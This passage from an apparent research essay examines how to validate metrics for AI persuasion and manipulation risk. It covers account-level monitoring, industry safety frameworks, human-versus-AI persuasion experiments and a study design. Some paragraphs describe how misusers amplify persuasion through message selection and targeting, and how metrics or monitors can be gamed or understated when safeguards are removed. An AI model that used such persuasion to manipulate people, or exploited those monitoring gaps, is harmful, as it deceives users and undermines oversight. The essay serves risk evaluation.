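Monitoring also becomes easier when a company looks at whole accounts. The same monitor would flag about one of 100 conversations from an ordinary account, but about 45 of 100 from an account that used half of them for manipulation. Random errors average out across an account's conversations, as they do when researchers average a model's messages, but errors that depend on the account don't. For example, the monitor might repeatedly flag a novelist who writes dialogue for con artists.

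Protecting susceptible people requires a person-level metric, which researchers can test only on groups. A scammer could also use a working score to choose targets, so a company might do better to protect everyone in a risky situation, such as a conversation about sending money to a stranger.

### What the official frameworks imply

The European Commission publishes a Code of Practice that providers of general-purpose AI models can sign. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter lists four risks that providers must always assess, including harmful manipulation. A provider analyses how likely and how severe each risk is, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards until it is.

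This is a decision about a model, so it needs model-level evidence. Providers set their own criteria for what is acceptable. Under the Code, evaluations should also be calibrated well enough to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A metric that only ranks models is unlikely to meet that standard, because the least persuasive of five models might still be too persuasive.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a more specific threshold, which Google calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in specified high-stakes settings, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The word "systematically" points to an average over many conversations, and "substantially" to the size of the effect, so this threshold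 requires a calibrated metric at the model level. The metric would also need to be validated against behaviour, not only attitudes.

Before the first release of a new frontier model, Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations and sets alert thresholds meant to flag that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. For later versions, it may run lighter checks, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below that level. The most serious error in such a check is for a model that is over the threshold to score below the alert level. The most important figure is therefore how often this happens, which a correlation doesn't show.

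The full tests involve people. King describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India, including simulated investments and choices of dietary supplements. Some participants talked with an AI explicitly told to manipulate them, some with an AI not told to do so, and some with no AI. Success in one domain did not predict success in another, and the AI was least effective on health. Google would therefore need to validate an automated metric separately in each domain where it uses one.

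In April 2025, OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating its models' persuasive abilities, although recent models had reached its "medium" risk level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, the company's main set of safety rules, through measures including limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

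OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers manipulation again. OpenAI (2026) presents the framework as an account of how its practices fit new legal requirements, including the EU Code. It lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks. The company defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it describes its approach as exploratory. It argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best addressed by measures like monitoring after release rather than by evaluating models beforehand.

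That implies a metric for conversations or accounts. OpenAI's argument is a good one when applied to influence operations, since their success depends on who runs them and how many people they reach, and a test before release can't measure either. But monitoring begins only once people are using the model, so it gives less warning. It also doesn't cover models that anyone can download and run privately, and it may miss what happens to a text after someone copies it to another website.

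These rules may change again. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### Are model averages enough for a release decision?

When a company releases a model, the total change in opinion is the average effect of a conversation multiplied by the number of conversations. If harm grows in proportion to that total, the company needs to know the average effect, and a metric that can't distinguish more persuasive messages from less persuasive ones may be good enough.

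However, harm may depend on a few large effects. Suppose model A moves everyone by 4 points, while model B moves 95% of people by 2 points and 5% by 42. Both have an average effect of 4 points, but B is probably more dangerous if people act on a belief only after a large change.

An experiment could still distinguish these models. If ratings in the control group have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the large effects occur regardless of people's views, the standard deviation would stay at 20 for A but rise to about 21.8 for B. With 1,000 people per model, that difference is nearly three standard errors. Researchers can also choose an outcome that captures large changes. In the experiments with expert persuaders, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Each of these percentages is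 an average, so researchers can address this objection while still measuring at the model level.

Experiments can miss very rare effects. If a model seriously harms one user in 10,000, an experiment with 4,000 people has about a two-in-three chance of including nobody who is harmed, even though the model would harm 10,000 people among 100 million users. Only monitoring of actual use is likely to detect such rare harm.

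Another objection is that people who misuse a model can generate many messages and keep only the best. Suppose model A's messages have an average effect of 9 pp with a standard deviation of 0.5, and model B's have an average of 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 messages is typically 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so someone who could identify it would get about 10.3 pp from A and 11.0 from B, even though A is more persuasive on average.

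B overtakes A only if the messages are selected fairly well. Someone who chose messages with a metric that correlated at 0.2 with their true effects would get about 9.3 pp from A and 9.0 pp from B, and the two models would be equal at a correlation of 0.4. A weak metric would therefore rarely change a ranking by averages, although it would make both models more persuasive. A campaign that tested its messages on real people could select much better than a weak metric would.

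People who misuse AI persuasion can also choose whom to target. In the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants in 14 ways, such as by demographics or politics, which gave 49 overlapping groups. The AI's advantage over human persuaders ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 percentage points and was statistically significant in 45 of the groups, so there was no large group for whom human persuaders were better. But someone who targeted only the most responsive group could expect a larger effect than the average.

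A release decision can be based on averages if researchers measure the model as a capable misuser would use it, with the strongest known prompt, selection method and choice of audience. Finding that prompt is a condition-level problem, so a metric that is valid only for ranking models under a standard prompt informs only part of the decision. Similarly, Google's policy is to try to give a model the extra software and computing power that others are likely to add.

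### What a human-level threshold can still warn of

Human-level persuasion is an obvious threshold and may once have been a useful one. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in a similar setting that found no significant difference between persuasion by Claude 3.5 and by humans. In their own August 2025 experiment, chatbots raised support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. That comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because the video lasted a minute at most.

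AI has also passed a stronger test, a comparison with expert persuaders in live text conversations. The experts included four world debating champions and fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Persuader | Effect on attitudes (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
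| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of the 318 human persuaders, and none was higher than the AI's. The highest was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater. They allowed for chance by pulling extreme estimates toward the group's average, but the conclusion was the same without that adjustment.

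"Human level" could therefore have meant anything from 4.7 to 9.7 pp, and a metric with a typical error of 2 points could not have reliably shown which of these thresholds a model had crossed. Frontier models have now passed all of them, so a human-level threshold no longer gives early warning about ordinary text conversations, though some narrower versions of it can still give warning.

One is persuasion at human speed. When the researchers limited AI to human message lengths and typing times, it did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 pp, interval −1.7 to 1.6). If a later model clearly beat experts under the same limits, that would show that AI had become more persuasive per word. A metric that counts claims might miss this, because the limits hold down the number of claims.

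A threshold could also be set for lasting change. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3). It was still ahead of the human persuaders, whose effect was no longer detectable. A threshold of 5 pp after six months, for example, would be well above what these models achieved. It would warn of a much more serious kind of influence, but each test would take half a year.

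The experiments also didn't cover every setting. Participants typed to strangers, and people may still be better than AI at persuading friends or patients, or at persuading in person. Even in text, the most ambitious test of behaviour involved only a £1 bonus. Participants gave 21.3 percentage points more of it to charity after talking with an AI than after an unrelated conversation, and 6.6 points more after talking with a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvasser had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effects on larger donations and votes are still unknown.

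Finally, the threshold can apply to other models. The date when a small, freely downloadable model becomes more persuasive than elite debaters would matter because its developer could not monitor its use or withdraw it. In all these cases, a metric validated against immediate attitude changes in text conversations would need new validation before anyone relied on it.

### Attitudes and behaviour

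A metric that predicts changes in people's attitudes well can still predict their actions poorly. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each participant talked with an AI about either one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or something non-political. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and submitted the form.

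The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the conditions that changed attitudes most didn't produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of five models and three kinds of conversation, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

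The clearest case is the strategy of giving people facts about the issue. It was among the best for attitudes but the worst of the eight for signing, at 16.2 pp, compared with 23.7 pp for a strategy that let the AI combine all the others. Across the 15 conditions, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support but at −0.15 with the effect on signing.

These correlations are imprecise. With 15 conditions, the interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight strategies, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Noise in the measured effects also pulls the correlations toward zero. For signing, the reported test of differences between the eight strategies implies that noise made up about 30% of the variation in their estimates. That is too little to reduce a near-perfect correlation to 0.18, but the true correlation could still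 be moderate. The 15 conditions also mix differences between models with differences between kinds of conversation, so they don't show directly whether ranking models by their effects on attitudes would give the wrong order for their effects on behaviour.

The fact-giving prompt was the worst strategy for getting signatures, but it is known to greatly increase the number of claims, so a claim count would probably have favoured it. Someone who chose a strategy by claim count would then have lost 7.5 pp, or about a third of the best strategy's effect.

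The audience also matters, because the effects on attitudes were mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the effects on signing were mostly among people who did. A test that recruits only opponents, as some persuasion experiments do, could miss a model that is unusually good at mobilising supporters.

AI outperformed professional canvassers at both changing attitudes and raising donations, so results for attitudes and behaviour don't always diverge. The AI that raised donations had a prompt suited to that goal, about what a donation would achieve. The safest course is to validate a metric against the outcome of concern, whether that is a vote, a payment or an opinion.

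### A validation design

To answer these questions, a validation study would first have to choose its models. Dementaviciute and colleagues used fifteen, and note that the standard error of a rank correlation is then about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. A worthless metric would therefore show a correlation above 0.52 or below −0.52 about one time in twenty. Even an observed correlation of 0.8 would have an interval from about 0.47 to 0.93. Reducing the standard error to 0.14 takes about fifty models.

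The set should include both models of widely varying ability and several close frontier models, with a separate result for each group. Suppose there are nine varied models and six close ones. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, 1,000 people per model give each average a standard error of about 0.6 points. That is enough for the varied group if its true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, since the noise ceiling would be 0.95. If the frontier models' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, their ceiling would be only 0.74. Using 4,000 people for each frontier model would raise it to 0.91.

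With a control group of 4,000, the study would need 37,000 people, about half as many as the largest experiment so far. Paying them at the same rate as before, for sessions of the same length, would cost roughly £150,000.

Even this study would provide little evidence about whether a metric can order close models. Researchers need about 20 independent pairs to distinguish a metric that is right about 80% of close pairs from one that guesses. Six models give only three pairs that share no model. Their 15 overlapping pairs provide somewhat more information, but researchers would probably have to combine results from several generations.

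Researchers should keep whole models out of the data they use to build or calibrate the metric. If they set aside random conversations instead, that data will still include other conversations by the same models. The metric could then do well by matching each model's style to how persuasive that model was, which wouldn't help with a new model. The most realistic test is to leave out the newest generation, since an early-warning indicator will be used on new models. Leaving out all of one developer's models would also show whether the metric depends on similarities between models from the same developer.

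The metric and the people should see the same models with the same prompts. If every model uses every prompt, the study can report three figures that a pooled correlation would mix together:

- the between-model correlation, with each model's results averaged over the same prompts
- the correlation across prompts, calculated separately for each model
- the within-model correlation across messages written with the same prompt

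Each of the three figures needs a confidence interval and a noise ceiling. Message length is a sensible baseline for all three, and the first should also have a capability score as a baseline.

The message-level test can be inexpensive. Researchers could have a model write 12 replies at each turn and randomly assign people to receive either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring reply. Suppose the replies' effects have a standard deviation of 1 pp and the metric correlates with them at 0.2, as in the earlier example of best-of-k selection. The two groups would then differ by about 0.65 pp per turn and, if the gains add up, by 4.6 pp after seven turns. About 300 people per group would be enough to detect the seven-turn difference. Comparing the highest-scoring replies with randomly chosen ones would halve the difference and require four times as many people.

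An indicator should report refusals separately, because they can distort a trend as well as a ranking. Suppose one generation refuses 10% of requests to persuade, and its completed messages score 50 on average. The next generation refuses 50%, and its completed messages score 70. If refusals count as zero, the average falls from 45 to 35, and an indicator based on it would show falling risk even though the newer model persuades better when it complies. The indicator would then understate the risk from anyone who can evade or remove the newer model's safeguards.

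Access to data is another obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues published measures calculated from the conversations with expert persuaders, but only 24 example transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research, doesn't allow the rest to be shared, partly because transcripts that record how much people were persuaded could help someone train a more persuasive model. Outside researchers therefore can't run a new metric on the unshared conversations. The institute could solve this by running their metrics itself and publishing only the correlations and errors.

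A metric that passes should be retested on each new generation of models, because its validity can decline, as it did for the surrogate in colorectal cancer. Developers might also start choosing or training models partly for low scores, which could lower the scores without making the models less persuasive.

Each new round should include at least one older model with downloadable weights, because its developer can't change or retire it. If that model's measured effect falls from 8 to 6 percentage points, the likely cause is a change in the participants or topics, and researchers can account for that before comparing new models with old ones. They should also decide in advance what counts as a failure of the metric. For the threshold in the first example, it could be a measured effect for any new model that is more than 2.5 points above the metric's prediction. After a failure, decisions about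 new models would have to be based on experiments with people until someone recalibrated the metric.
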